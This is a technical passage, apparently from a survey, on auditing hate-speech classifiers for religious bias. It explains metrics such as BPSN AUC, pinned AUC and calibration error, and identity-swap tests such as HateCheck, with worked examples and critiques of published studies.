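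*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do et al., 2026) uses the demographic parity gap as its main example in a method for choosing between classifiers. Each classifier's value is its accuracy, minus its cost, minus its fairness gap times a weight chosen by the user. In the invented case, ignoring cost, a weight of 1 gives the perfect classifier a value of 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. A classifier that flags nothing is right about the 1,600 harmless posts out of 2,000 and has no gap, so its value is also 0.80. With any weight above 1, the method would select the classifier that flags nothing. The method also works with other fairness gaps, including equalised odds, which would not cause this problem.

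A platform can calculate flagging rates without anyone labelling the posts. In the method of Kher and colleagues, the demographic parity gap can be updated immediately, while equalised odds can't be updated until the true labels are available. A platform could therefore use flagging rates to detect sudden changes. If the share of posts about Sikhs that it flags doubles overnight, someone should read a sample to find out whether the amount of hatred has changed or the classifier has.

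### Equal precision and equal accuracy

Precision also depends on the base rate:

precision = b × TPR ÷ [b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR]

The precision gap is the difference between two groups' precision. It shows whether a flag on a post about Muslims is as trustworthy as a flag on a post about Christians. This matters because moderators may start to dismiss flags that are usually wrong. But if the base rates differ, a classifier can't have both equal precision and equal error rates unless it never flags a harmless post. To reach 77% precision on posts about Christians while still catching 80% of the hateful ones, the classifier in the table would have to flag only 2.6% of the harmless ones. It would then be almost four times as likely to flag a harmless post about Muslims (10%) as one about Christians.

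Accuracy has a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues show that when base rates differ between groups, a classifier generally cannot have both equal accuracy and equal error rates. The exception is a classifier that is equally good at catching hateful posts and passing harmless ones. If it gets 85% of each right, its accuracy is 85% whatever the base rate. Gupta and colleagues recommend equal accuracy for target detection, where mistaking one group for another is equally bad in either direction. In moderation, a wrongly removed post and a missed attack harm different people, so an auditor needs to see the two error rates separately.

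### Comparing scores instead of decisions

If the classifier outputs scores, an auditor can look for bias without choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds of text perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Borkan and colleagues defined three versions that differ in where the hateful and harmless texts come from:

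subgroup AUC = P(hateful text about the group scores higher than harmless text about the group)

BPSN AUC = P(hateful background text scores higher than harmless text about the group)

BNSP AUC = P(hateful text about the group scores higher than harmless background text)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where positive means hateful, and BNSP for the reverse. Here is a small invented example with three texts of each kind:

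| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Hateful, about Muslims | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 |
| Harmless, about Muslims | 0.65, 0.45, 0.25 |
| Hateful, background | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |
| Harmless, background | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

Each AUC compares nine pairs. All the hateful texts about Muslims score above all the harmless ones about Muslims, so the subgroup AUC is 1. They also score above the harmless background texts, so the BNSP AUC is 1. The hateful background text at 0.80 scores above all three harmless texts about Muslims, the one at 0.60 scores above two and the one at 0.40 scores above one, so the BPSN AUC is six out of nine, or 0.67. The classifier can tell hatred of Muslims from harmless talk about them, but it gives texts about Muslims higher scores than comparable background texts.

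This pattern causes different errors at different thresholds. At 0.35, the classifier flags all the hateful texts but also two of the three harmless texts about Muslims. At 0.70, it flags no harmless texts but misses two of the three hateful background texts. An auditor who measured only false positive rates at 0.70 would find no bias.

The first version of Perspective API's toxicity model had the same weakness. On artificial sentences containing the word "homosexual", Borkan and colleagues measured a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0, but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. A harmless sentence with this word scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. No religious term was among the 20 terms with the worst results in this test, but the test sentences were very simple, and the model showed more bias on real comments.

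A low BPSN AUC can have causes other than bias. If the background contains a lot of veiled hatred that the classifier scores low, the BPSN AUC will be low for every group. The auditor should therefore compare a group's value with those of other groups and with the overall AUC. The share of hateful texts in each set does not distort the value, because it uses only harmless texts about the group and hateful texts from outside it.

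AUC also misses shifts that are too small to put a harmless text above a hateful one. Borkan and colleagues simulated such a shift and found that all three AUCs were at least 0.99. To detect it, they proposed the average equality gap, which compares hateful texts with hateful texts, or harmless with harmless:

average equality gap = 0.5 − P(background text scores higher than text of the same kind about the group)

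The average equality gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and positive values mean that texts about the group get higher scores. The paper also defines it as an area between curves, with a formula that gives the opposite sign, but its tables use the sign described here. In the early Perspective model, sentences with "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99, but the average equality gap for harmless sentences was 0.26. The word raised the scores of harmless sentences, but rarely above those of toxic ones. A site with a low threshold could still flag these harmless sentences. None of these metrics, including the average equality gap, detects a difference when one group's scores are more spread out but have the same average, and the scores of hateful and harmless texts still do not overlap.

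A good AUC does not guarantee good decisions either. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API had an AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, but it missed three quarters of the hateful texts at the threshold they used. For prompted models that return only a label, AUC loses its main advantage because it becomes the average of two rates at a single threshold. For example, the BPSN AUC becomes the average of the share of hateful background texts the model catches and the share of harmless texts about the group it lets through. Reporting the two rates separately is more informative.

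### Pinned AUC and why its authors replaced it

Before proposing these metrics, the Jigsaw team used a single metric called pinned AUC. To calculate it for one group, an auditor combines texts about the group with an equal number randomly sampled from all texts, then calculates the ordinary AUC on this new test set.

Dixon and colleagues introduced pinned AUC because AUC within each group can hide bias. They simulated a classifier that gave higher scores to all comments containing "short" than to comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC was 0.93 within each of the three sets, so the classifier looked fair. The pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, which correctly identified the affected group.

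All five authors of that paper later helped to write a critique of the metric. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, show that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs: the one for the background alone, the subgroup AUC, the BPSN AUC and the BNSP AUC. The weights are the shares of hateful–harmless pairs of each type, so they depend on the base rates. If h is the hateful share of texts about the group and b the hateful share of the other half, the weight of the BPSN AUC is:

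b × (1 − h) ÷ [(b + h) × (2 − b − h)]

In the twelve-text example, the BPSN AUC is 0.67 and the other three AUCs are 1. The table shows how pinned AUC changes with the share of hateful posts about Muslims if the scores keep the same pattern. Half of the background is hateful in every case.

| Hateful share of posts about Muslims | Weight of the BPSN AUC | Pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 0.82 |
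| 30% | 36% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.92 |
| 97% | 2% | 0.99 |

The classifier is equally biased in every row. But when 97% of the posts are hateful, as in the HateXplain sentences with Muslim terms, the result barely reflects this bias because so few posts are harmless.

As part of the critique, Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective API on a set of artificial sentences, half of them toxic for each identity term. They then randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", which made 66% of the remaining "gay" sentences toxic, and repeated this 100 times. The average pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. The score rose because the BPSN AUC for "gay" was only 0.57, and the deletions cut its weight in the pinned AUC from 25% to 17%.

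Pinned AUC remained in use after the critique. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, suggests ranking groups by pinned AUC, with the lowest value indicating the most bias. This ranking can be wrong if base rates differ. Going by the table above, a religion with few hateful posts would seem to suffer more bias than one with many, even if the classifier shifted both groups' scores equally. Hartmann and colleagues also compared groups using pinned AUC. They mention its creators' doubts but call it the most reliable threshold-independent option. Their choice did little harm because they balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group, which removes the main fault, and also reported false positive and false negative rates. Even on balanced data, pinned AUC mixes over-flagging and under-flagging in one number, so the three separate AUCs are the better choice.

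### Combining the scores of several groups

Three AUCs for each of ten groups make 30 numbers. To compare classifiers more easily, researchers often combine each type of AUC across groups with a generalised mean:

M = [(m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + m_Nᵖ) ÷ N]^(1/p)

Here m₁ to m_N are the values for the N groups. If p is 1, this is the ordinary average. The lower p is, the closer the result comes to the worst group's value. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) credits this method to a competition that the Google team behind the AUC metrics ran on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. The competition used p = −5 and covered nine groups, including Christians, Jews and Muslims. A classifier's final score was the average of its overall AUC and the three generalised means.

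If the BPSN AUC is 0.98 for two religions and 0.50 for a third, the ordinary average is 0.82, but the generalised mean with p = −5 is 0.61. A developer therefore cannot easily make up for failing one group by doing well on the others. The penalty for failing one group shrinks as the number of groups grows. With eight groups at 0.98 and one at 0.50, the generalised mean is 0.74.

The combined figure also doesn't show which groups are most affected. Mathew and colleagues calculated it for the ten communities that were targeted in at least 100 posts. Annotators could also choose Christians, Hindus and Buddhists, but none of these reached 100, so the published bias scores cover only two religions, Islam and Judaism, combined with eight other communities. Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) studied Brazilian Instagram comments in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*.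 They included words for Catholics, evangelicals, atheists and followers of Afro-Brazilian religions, but published one score per metric for all their religious, racial, gender and political terms together. Their best classifier has a BPSN AUC of 0.97, but the result for a small religion could be much worse. Auditors studying religious bias should publish each group's values and use the generalised mean only as a summary.

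### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the texts that score about 0.7 should be hateful. If this holds for the background posts but only 50% of the posts about Muslims with that score are hateful, the classifier is overconfident on posts about Muslims.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts the texts into bins by score, for example 15 bins of equal width, and calculates:

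ECE = Σ (share of texts in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share of hateful texts in the bin|

calibration gap = ECE(group) − ECE

The calibration gap shows whether a score is less reliable for one group than for the rest. It has no direction, because the absolute values treat overconfidence and underconfidence alike. A simpler measure keeps the direction:

signed calibration difference = average score − share of hateful texts

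This is positive if the scores are too high overall, but errors can cancel out when scores are too high for some posts and too low for others.

Perfect calibration does not make error rates equal. Suppose a classifier gives every post a score of either 0.05 or 0.55, and both scores are exactly right for both religions. It gives 0.55 to 500 of the 1,000 posts about Muslims and to 100 of the 1,000 about Christians, which matches the base rates of 30% and 10% in the first table. With a threshold of 0.5, the results are:

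| | Posts about Muslims | Posts about Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 |
| Precision | 55% | 55% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 225 of 700 (32%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Hateful posts missed | 25 of 300 (8%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

Harmless posts about Muslims are over six times as likely to be flagged as harmless posts about Christians, while the classifier misses a much larger share of hateful posts about Christians. Good calibration therefore does not prove that a classifier is fair, because its error rates can still differ between religious groups.

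### A baseline on Civil Comments

Surana applied several of these metrics to one classifier. The study fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on 160,000 Civil Comments and tested it on the 20,000 mentioned earlier. The baseline model had no correction for bias. Its overall results look good, with an AUC of 0.940, an error rate of 5.35% and an ECE of 0.013. Its results for comments about religious groups are worse:

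| Comments mentioning | Number | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Error gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 247 | 0.868 | 0.823 | +9.3 points | +0.061 |
| Jews | 83 | 0.885 | 0.850 | +11.6 points | +0.134 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.933 | 0.912 | +3.8 points | +0.032 |

The BPSN AUC is lowest for Muslims. About 18% of the time, the model gives a random harmless comment that mentions Muslims a higher score than a random toxic comment that does not, compared with 9% for Christians. This suggests that mentions of Muslims raise the score. Surana treats a low BPSN AUC together with a high BNSP AUC as the sign of this problem, but omits the BNSP AUC for Muslims and Jews, so only the first condition can be checked for them. The subgroup AUC is also lower for Muslims and Jews than for Christians, so the model is worse at telling toxic from harmless comments that mention those groups.

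The error gap is the group's error rate minus the background's at a threshold of 0.5. It counts false positives and false negatives together, so it depends on the base rate. Suppose a classifier misses 40% of toxic comments and flags 2% of harmless ones in every group. Its error rate is 5.0% if 8% of the comments are toxic and 7.7% if 15% are, which is roughly the share among comments about Muslims in this corpus. This gap of 2.7 points comes from the base rates alone. The gap of 9.3 points for Muslims is probably too large for base rates to explain fully, but it does not measure over-flagging. The gap for Jews is larger, at 11.6 points, but the difference amounts to about two of the 83 comments, so it does not show that Jews are worse off than Muslims.

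### Is the calibration gap real?

Surana describes the calibration gaps as a hidden fairness violation because every gap is positive and every confidence interval excludes zero. But expected calibration error (ECE) is almost always above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. If a bin holds five comments that each have a 30% chance of being toxic, the share that turn out toxic can be 20% or 40% but not 30%, so the bin shows an error of at least 10 points. Such errors nearly vanish with thousands of comments, but not with 83 comments in 15 bins.

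*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measures this bias in simulations of perfectly calibrated models and shows how it depends on sample size. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls the mechanism "folding", because taking absolute values turns random errors in both directions into positive ones. According to the same paper, raw gaps between subgroups mix differences in calibration with differences in sample size.

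A rough calculation shows how much this matters here. If a perfectly calibrated classifier scores n comments, its expected ECE is approximately:

(0.8 ÷ √n) × Σ √[w × p × (1 − p)]

For each bin, w is the share of comments in it and p is their average score. The middle column below shows a hypothetical case where 60% of comments fall in the lowest bin, with an average score of 0.02, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 14 bins.

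| Comments | Expected ECE with perfect calibration | ECE that Surana measured |
|---|---|---|
| 83 (Jews) | 0.09 | 0.144 |
| 247 (Muslims) | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 474 (Christians) | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| 18,217 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

The assumed spread of scores is a guess. If only 20% of comments lie outside the lowest bin, the expected values are about a quarter lower. In either case, noise could account for half or more of the measured error for each religion.

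The other groups in the study fit this explanation. Across all eight identity groups, ECE ranges from 0.039 to 0.144 and is generally higher for groups with fewer comments. Random error should shrink with the square root of the sample size. Multiplying each group's ECE by the square root of its number of comments gives values between 0.91 and 1.45, a proportionally much narrower range. Noise may not be the only cause, because groups with few test comments also had few training comments, so the model may have learned less about them.

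The evidence of real miscalibration is strongest for Jews. With 83 comments, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier would vary by only about 0.02 from sample to sample, so an ECE of 0.144 would be unusual. But the size of the miscalibration is uncertain, and there is little support for the claim that it is twice as bad for Jews as for Muslims. For Muslims and Christians, whether the evidence shows real miscalibration depends on how the scores are distributed. The bootstrap intervals do not help, because they have the same upward bias as the ECE.

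An auditor can check a calibration gap with a simple simulation:

1. Take the classifier's scores for the 83 comments.
2. Give each comment an artificial label that is "toxic" with a probability equal to its score, so that the classifier is perfectly calibrated by construction.
3. Calculate ECE with these labels.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the result is as high as the real ECE.

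If it rarely is, the miscalibration is probably real. Alternatively, *V-ECE* (2026) proposes a different estimator that learns a correction to the scores on some of the data and tests it on the rest. Noise in the correction can only lower this estimate, so a gap that remains is more convincing.

In an audit of deepfake detectors, *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that correcting the estimate reduced every subgroup's estimated calibration error by a factor of two to four. Part of the problem there was the handling of tied scores, so Surana's figures would not necessarily fall as much. The BPSN AUCs do not have this upward bias, so they are better evidence of a difference between Muslims and Christians.

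### Matching the metric to the use

If a site removes flagged posts automatically, the error rates at the threshold it uses matter most. Surana's baseline scored only 0.5% of the harmless comments about Muslims above 0.9. A site that removed only comments scoring above 0.9 would therefore rarely delete harmless comments about Muslims, despite the baseline's low BPSN AUC. But it would miss more abuse than it would with a lower threshold.

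If moderators review posts in order of score, the ranking matters rather than a threshold. Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm can then be reversed. On a site that checks every comment before publication, comments with an over-scored word may be reviewed first and appear sooner, which disadvantages other commenters. If the site publishes all the comments in a batch, the order may make no difference to commenters.

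Many sites combine the two approaches and send only uncertain cases to moderators. Surana simulated this by setting aside the comments the baseline was least confident about. With 10% set aside, the error gap for Muslims on the remaining comments fell from 9.3 to 2.2 points. With 20% set aside it was 0.8 points, but with 30% it rose to 3.7, which may be chance given how few comments were left. The gap for comments about white people stayed above 11 points because the model made many of those errors with high confidence.

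Researchers who measure how common hatred is need something else again. In the first table, the classifier has equal error rates, but counting its flags suggests that 31% of posts about Muslims and 17% of those about Christians are hateful. The true figures are 30% and 10%. Hatred of Muslims is really three times as common, but it appears less than twice as common. If the error rates for each group are known, this formula corrects the count:

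base rate = (share flagged − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For Christians, that gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 10%. The correction works poorly when hateful posts are rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, as in HateDay's random tweets, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate changes the estimate by about 1.4 points, twice the true figure. Averaging calibrated scores avoids the need for a threshold, but calibration measured on an academic corpus may not hold on a live feed with a different base rate.

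| Use of the classifier | Metrics to compare between groups | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | False positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use | Different gaps at other thresholds; low precision when hatred is rare |
| Ranking posts for human review | BPSN and BNSP AUC; subgroup AUC for ranking within one group | Small shifts in scores, which the average equality gap can reveal |
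| Sending uncertain posts to moderators | Error rates on the posts that moderators do not see; calibration, corrected for sample size | Confident mistakes, if the auditor reports only averages |
| Measuring how common hatred is | Signed calibration difference, or flag counts corrected with each group's own error rates | Changes in calibration or error rates between the test data and the live feed |

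## Testing whether the name of the group changes the verdict

A classifier can have a higher false positive rate for posts about Jews than for posts about Christians even if neither name affects its verdicts. Suppose it wrongly flags 15% of posts that quote abuse in order to condemn it and 1% of all other harmless posts, whichever religion they mention. If 30% of the harmless posts about Jews quote abuse and only 5% of those about Christians do, the false positive rates are 5.2% and 1.7%. The gap affects users, but it comes from differences in what people write about the two groups. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, describe this as the drawback of comparing subsets. The texts differ in topic, style and vocabulary as well as in the group they mention, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the name.

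### Swapping the name and keeping the sentence

An identity-swap test removes those differences. The auditor writes a template such as "I live with two ___", fills the gap with each group's name in turn and compares the classifier's outputs. Everything else in the sentence stays the same, so a consistent difference must come from the name. (Prompted models sometimes give different answers to the same text, so it is worth running each version several times to see how often the verdict changes without any swap.)

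Garg, Perot and colleagues named the underlying requirement counterfactual token fairness in 2019. For a sentence x and a copy x′ that names another group, it says:

|score(x) − score(x′)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. In Hartmann and colleagues' averages, "Being Muslim is fun" and "Being Christian is fun" differ by 0.06, so the pair passes if ε is 0.10 and fails if it is 0.05. The requirement makes sense only if both versions should get the same label, which is harder to ensure for religions than it looks.

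### HateCheck and the religions it leaves out

Later swap tests mostly build on *HateCheck*, a set of sentences by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hatred, then chose 29 functions, or kinds of statement that a classifier should label correctly. Eighteen are hateful, such as threats, slurs and hatred phrased as a question. The other eleven are harmless but resemble hatred, such as "No ___ deserves to die" or a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. Five annotators read every sentence. If fewer than four confirmed a sentence's label, the researchers dropped it and every other sentence from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

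The seven groups in HateCheck are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, immigrants and Muslims, the only religious group. HateCheck can therefore show whether a classifier handles a sentence about Muslims differently from the same sentence about immigrants, but not whether Muslims fare worse than Christians or Jews.

The original tests found large differences for some classifiers. A BERT model trained on one Twitter corpus correctly classified 72% of the sentences naming Muslims but only 35% of the same sentences naming women. Perspective API, tested in December 2020, was about 80% accurate for every group. This is limited evidence of equal treatment, because accuracy combines results for hateful and harmless sentences. Of the 421 templates that HateCheck fills in for all seven groups, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. If a classifier flags 300 of the hateful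 sentences and passes 36 of the harmless ones for one group, but flags 290 and passes 46 for another, its accuracy is the same for both groups even though it flags more sentences of both kinds for the first.

A comparison between groups also does not reveal errors they all share. Perspective API wrongly flagged 46% of HateCheck's positive statements, such as "I love ___". To detect such over-flagging, an auditor needs to check the error rates themselves and, ideally, add a version of each sentence that names no protected group.

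Several teams have extended HateCheck to other languages, but only one of the extensions helps much with comparing religions. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) covers ten languages with 36,582 cases. Each language has only one religious group: Jews in Arabic, German, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, and Muslims in Dutch, French, Hindi, Italian and Mandarin. Comparing results for Jews in German with results for Muslims in French would not be a fair comparison of religions, because native speakers adapted the sentences to each language instead of translating them literally. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a separate suite for Hindi, adds tests that mix languages. It also found that models were biased towards particular target communities.

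*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) is the exception, a test suite for Singapore that covers Buddhists, Christians, Hindus and Muslims in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. The researchers fine-tuned five models on English, Mandarin and Malay hate speech corpora and calculated F1 for each group. The table shows the average and the two best models.

| Group | Average of five models | Mistral | SeaLLM |
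|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Hindus | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Christians | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Buddhists | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

On average these models caught only 41% of the hateful sentences and passed 78% of the harmless ones, so the lower scores for the other three religions probably reflect hateful sentences the models missed. That fits the earlier prediction that classifiers under-flag religions that rarely appear in their training data. One of the training corpora, HateXplain, contains few attacks on Christians, Hindus or Buddhists. The evidence is still thin, because F1 does not separate the two kinds of error and the models date from 2023 or earlier. Annotators also checked only about half of the 21,152 generated sentences, so the four religions may not have exactly the same templates in the final test.

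*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores between 80% and 89% in these languages. Religion was among the categories that models handled best, but the main results combine all religions, so they do not show whether models were equally accurate for Muslims and Hindus, for example.

### Higher scores for sentences about Muslims

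Jin and colleagues used HateCheck to measure how much each name shifts a classifier's score. They kept the 333 templates that produce exactly one sentence for each of the seven groups and contain no slur aimed at a particular group. For each template, they took the median of the seven scores and subtracted it from each score:

shift for a group = average over templates of (score for the group − median score for the template)

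If one template scores 0.60 for women, 0.65 for disabled people, 0.70 for trans people, 0.72 for immigrants, 0.78 for gay people, 0.80 for Muslims and 0.85 for Black people, the median is 0.72. The shift from the median is +0.08 for Muslims and −0.12 for women.

The test covered HateBERT and ToxDect-roberta (two open research models), Perspective API, and two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for screening text. All five gave higher scores to sentences about Muslims, gay people and Black people, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The largest shift, 34 points for sentences about Black people, came from ToxDect-roberta, whose developers had trained it to reduce such bias. The larger Llama Guard model had smaller shifts than the smaller one.

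The result for Muslims is consistent across quite different models, but it only shows that "Muslims" scores higher than the median of these seven groups. If the list had included Jews, Christians and Hindus, the median would have been different, and so might the shift. The average also combines hateful templates, where a higher score helps Muslims, with harmless ones, where it hurts them.

Jin and colleagues used GPT-HateCheck to see how this affects decisions. It contains more natural sentences, written by GPT-3.5, for the same groups and most of the same functions. The table shows precision and recall for Muslims and women.

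| Classifier | Precision, Muslims | Recall, Muslims | Precision, women | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 84% | 85% | 77% | 59% |
| ToxDect-roberta | 84% | 97% | 71% | 25% |
| Perspective API | 96% | 95% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 91% | 95% | 99% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 100% | 99% | 100% | 83% |

Every classifier missed far more hatred of women than hatred of Muslims. Perspective API and the smaller Llama Guard had slightly lower precision for Muslims, as one would expect if naming Muslims raises scores. But GPT-3.5 wrote different sentences for each group, so this is again a comparison of subsets, and the hatred of women may be subtler in this collection.

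A rough correction helps to separate the two explanations. Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's average shift, as measured on HateCheck, from its scores on GPT-HateCheck. For Perspective API, recall rose from 62% to 78% for women and fell from 95% to 94% for Muslims. The gap therefore shrank from 33 points to 16, which suggests that the names caused about half of it. The same subtraction hardly changed the results for ToxDect-roberta and Llama Guard, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1. For them it says little about the cause. (Jin and colleagues published the final version of the paper in April 2025.)

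Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026, *When to Invoke*) instead ask a language model for the probability that a sentence is implicit hatred, subtract the probability it gives when a placeholder replaces the group's name, and calculate the variance of these differences across groups. Subtracting the placeholder's probability does not affect the variance, because it is the same for every group. A model that raised the probability by 0.3 whenever a sentence named any group would therefore have zero variance and appear perfectly fair.

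They also calculate a variance for each group across sentences, but this can miss bias too. If "Muslims" added 0.2 to every sentence's score, the variance for Muslims would be zero. To find out whether a religion's name raises scores, an auditor needs the average signed difference, as in Jin and colleagues' method.

### Errors on identical sentences

Wang and Song counted errors instead of comparing scores. In September 2026 they gave their four language models the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups. They call their measure the within-template excess error:

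excess error for a group = average over templates of (error for the group − average error for the other six groups)

The error is 1 if the model gets a sentence wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Hateful templates give the excess false negative rate, and harmless ones the excess false positive rate. Here is an invented case with ten hateful templates:

| Template | Missed for Muslims | Missed for the other six groups | Difference |
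|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 of 6 | +1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | +0.67 |
| 3 | Yes | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 3 of 6 | −0.50 |
| 5 to 10 | No | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.17, so the excess is 1.17 ÷ 10, or 11.7 percentage points. Template 3 is hard for every group, so it doesn't affect the excess. An auditor would get the same answer by subtracting the other groups' average miss rate (18.3%) from the rate for Muslims (30%). The comparison is controlled because it uses only templates that exist for every group.

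These are the results for hateful templates, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last column shows how often changing the name changed the verdict.

| Model | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants | Templates with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | +8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | +2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | +4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | +0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) | 6.2% |
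| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) | 0.9% |

Three models missed more hatred of women than of other groups in otherwise identical sentences, and Hy4 Preview also missed more hatred of immigrants. Wang and Song report intervals that include zero for all other groups, including Muslims, so they did not establish that any model missed more hatred of Muslims. Their table of exact figures does not include Muslims.

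The seven excesses for a model must add up to zero, because each group is part of the comparison for the others. A negative figure for one group may therefore only reflect the model's failures with another. On Hy4 Preview, women are at +8.3 and immigrants at +2.9, so the other five groups must average about −2.2. That average is hard to reconcile with the statement that all five groups' intervals include zero, but it does not point to extra misses for Muslims.

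The models' explanations offer some evidence of what went wrong, though they may not reflect how the models reached their answers. Hy4 Preview missed 30 templates for women that it got right for other groups. In 22 of them, the model explained the sentence about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but recognised an attack on a protected group when the sentence was about at least one other group. With immigrants, it sometimes classed hostility as comment on immigration policy. This second pattern is worth looking for in posts about Muslims, since much hostility towards them also takes the form of arguments about immigration or security.

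Adding a definition to the prompt did not solve the problem. Wang and Song used HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex and religion among the protected characteristics. The excess for women on Hy4 Preview fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and the model treated immigrants as unprotected. A definition that lists only "religion" might lead a model to exclude atheists or people who have left a religion in the same way, so auditors testing these groups should name them in the prompt.

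### Why most of the false positive gaps disappeared

Before controlling for the sentence, GLM-5.3-Flash had a false positive rate of 10.4% for texts about Black people and at most 3.6% for every other group. When the comparison used identical templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the original gap came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves in a friendly or neutral way. HateCheck includes these for only some of its groups, and they accounted for 8 of the model's 13 false positives about Black people.

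Wang and Song also attribute the remaining 3.6-point gap to reclaimed slurs. That cannot be right, because the controlled comparison excludes templates that exist for only some groups. The gap, which is based on about five sentences, looks like a small effect of the group's name.

In audits of religious groups, this means a false positive gap between two subsets could come largely from a few kinds of text that are common in one and rare in the other. Quotations are probably one of these kinds. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of HateCheck's 173 sentences that quote hatred to condemn it, and these errors were spread evenly across groups. A swap test would show no bias, but if people quote and condemn antisemitic abuse more often than abuse of Christians, the model will still flag more harmless posts about Jews, as in the example at the start of this section.

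The low BPSN AUC that Surana measured for Muslims is open to the same doubt, because comments about Muslims in that corpus may be angrier or discuss violence more often. Jin and colleagues' results make it plausible that the name itself has an effect, but those results come from other classifiers and don't include Christians for comparison.

Wang and Song's results are too limited to show that false positive gaps are usually artefacts. They tested four recent prompted models, all from Chinese developers, on only 96 harmless templates, so one error changes a group's rate by about one percentage point. Even a model that flagged none of the 96 sentences about Muslims could have an underlying false positive rate of almost 4% on sentences of this kind. The results also may not apply to older systems still in use, since the older classifier that Dixon and colleagues trained on Wikipedia comments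 flagged harmless sentences because of the group names in them.

### Sentences that do not survive the swap

HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and come without a thread, image or author. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour and other cases where people disagree about what is hateful. They warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, and recommend testing on real posts as well. HateCheck has also been public since 2020, so current language models may have seen its sentences and labels in training.

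The bigger problem for religions is that their names are often not interchangeable. "Jews control the banks" repeats an old conspiracy myth, while "Buddhists control the banks" is merely odd. "She wears a hijab because she is Muslim" makes no sense with "Hindu". A template that works for every religion therefore has to be generic, such as "I hate ___", and cannot test the stereotypes and coded insults that target one religion, which classifiers are most likely to miss. If a classifier's verdicts stay the same when "Jews" is swapped with other names, that may be almost no evidence of how well it detects antisemitism.

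The choice of word matters too. "Muslims" refers to people and "Islam" to a religion, and HateCheck tests only names for people. "I hate Islam" is hateful under the scheme of Ramponi and colleagues but probably not under the UK government's definition. An auditor should therefore test the two separately, swapping "Muslims" with "Christians" and "Islam" with "Christianity". The grammatical form of the name can also affect the result. "A Jew" may sound harsher to some readers than "a Jewish person", whereas "a Christian" has no such alternative. Multilingual HateCheck notes that in German the form of the name changes with case and gender.

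To get around these limits, some researchers have a language model rewrite sentences. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a model to change the groups named in existing posts. This produced 15,175 new posts when the model could use any replacement and 21,562 when it was limited to a fixed list of terms. The method gives longer and more realistic texts, but someone has to check that they still make sense. *BTC-SAM* (2025), which generated test sentences for sentiment classifiers, found that its language model sometimes confused Sikhs with Muslims. Changing "Muslim" to "Sikh" but leaving a reference to Ramadan would test how the classifier handles text that makes no sense.

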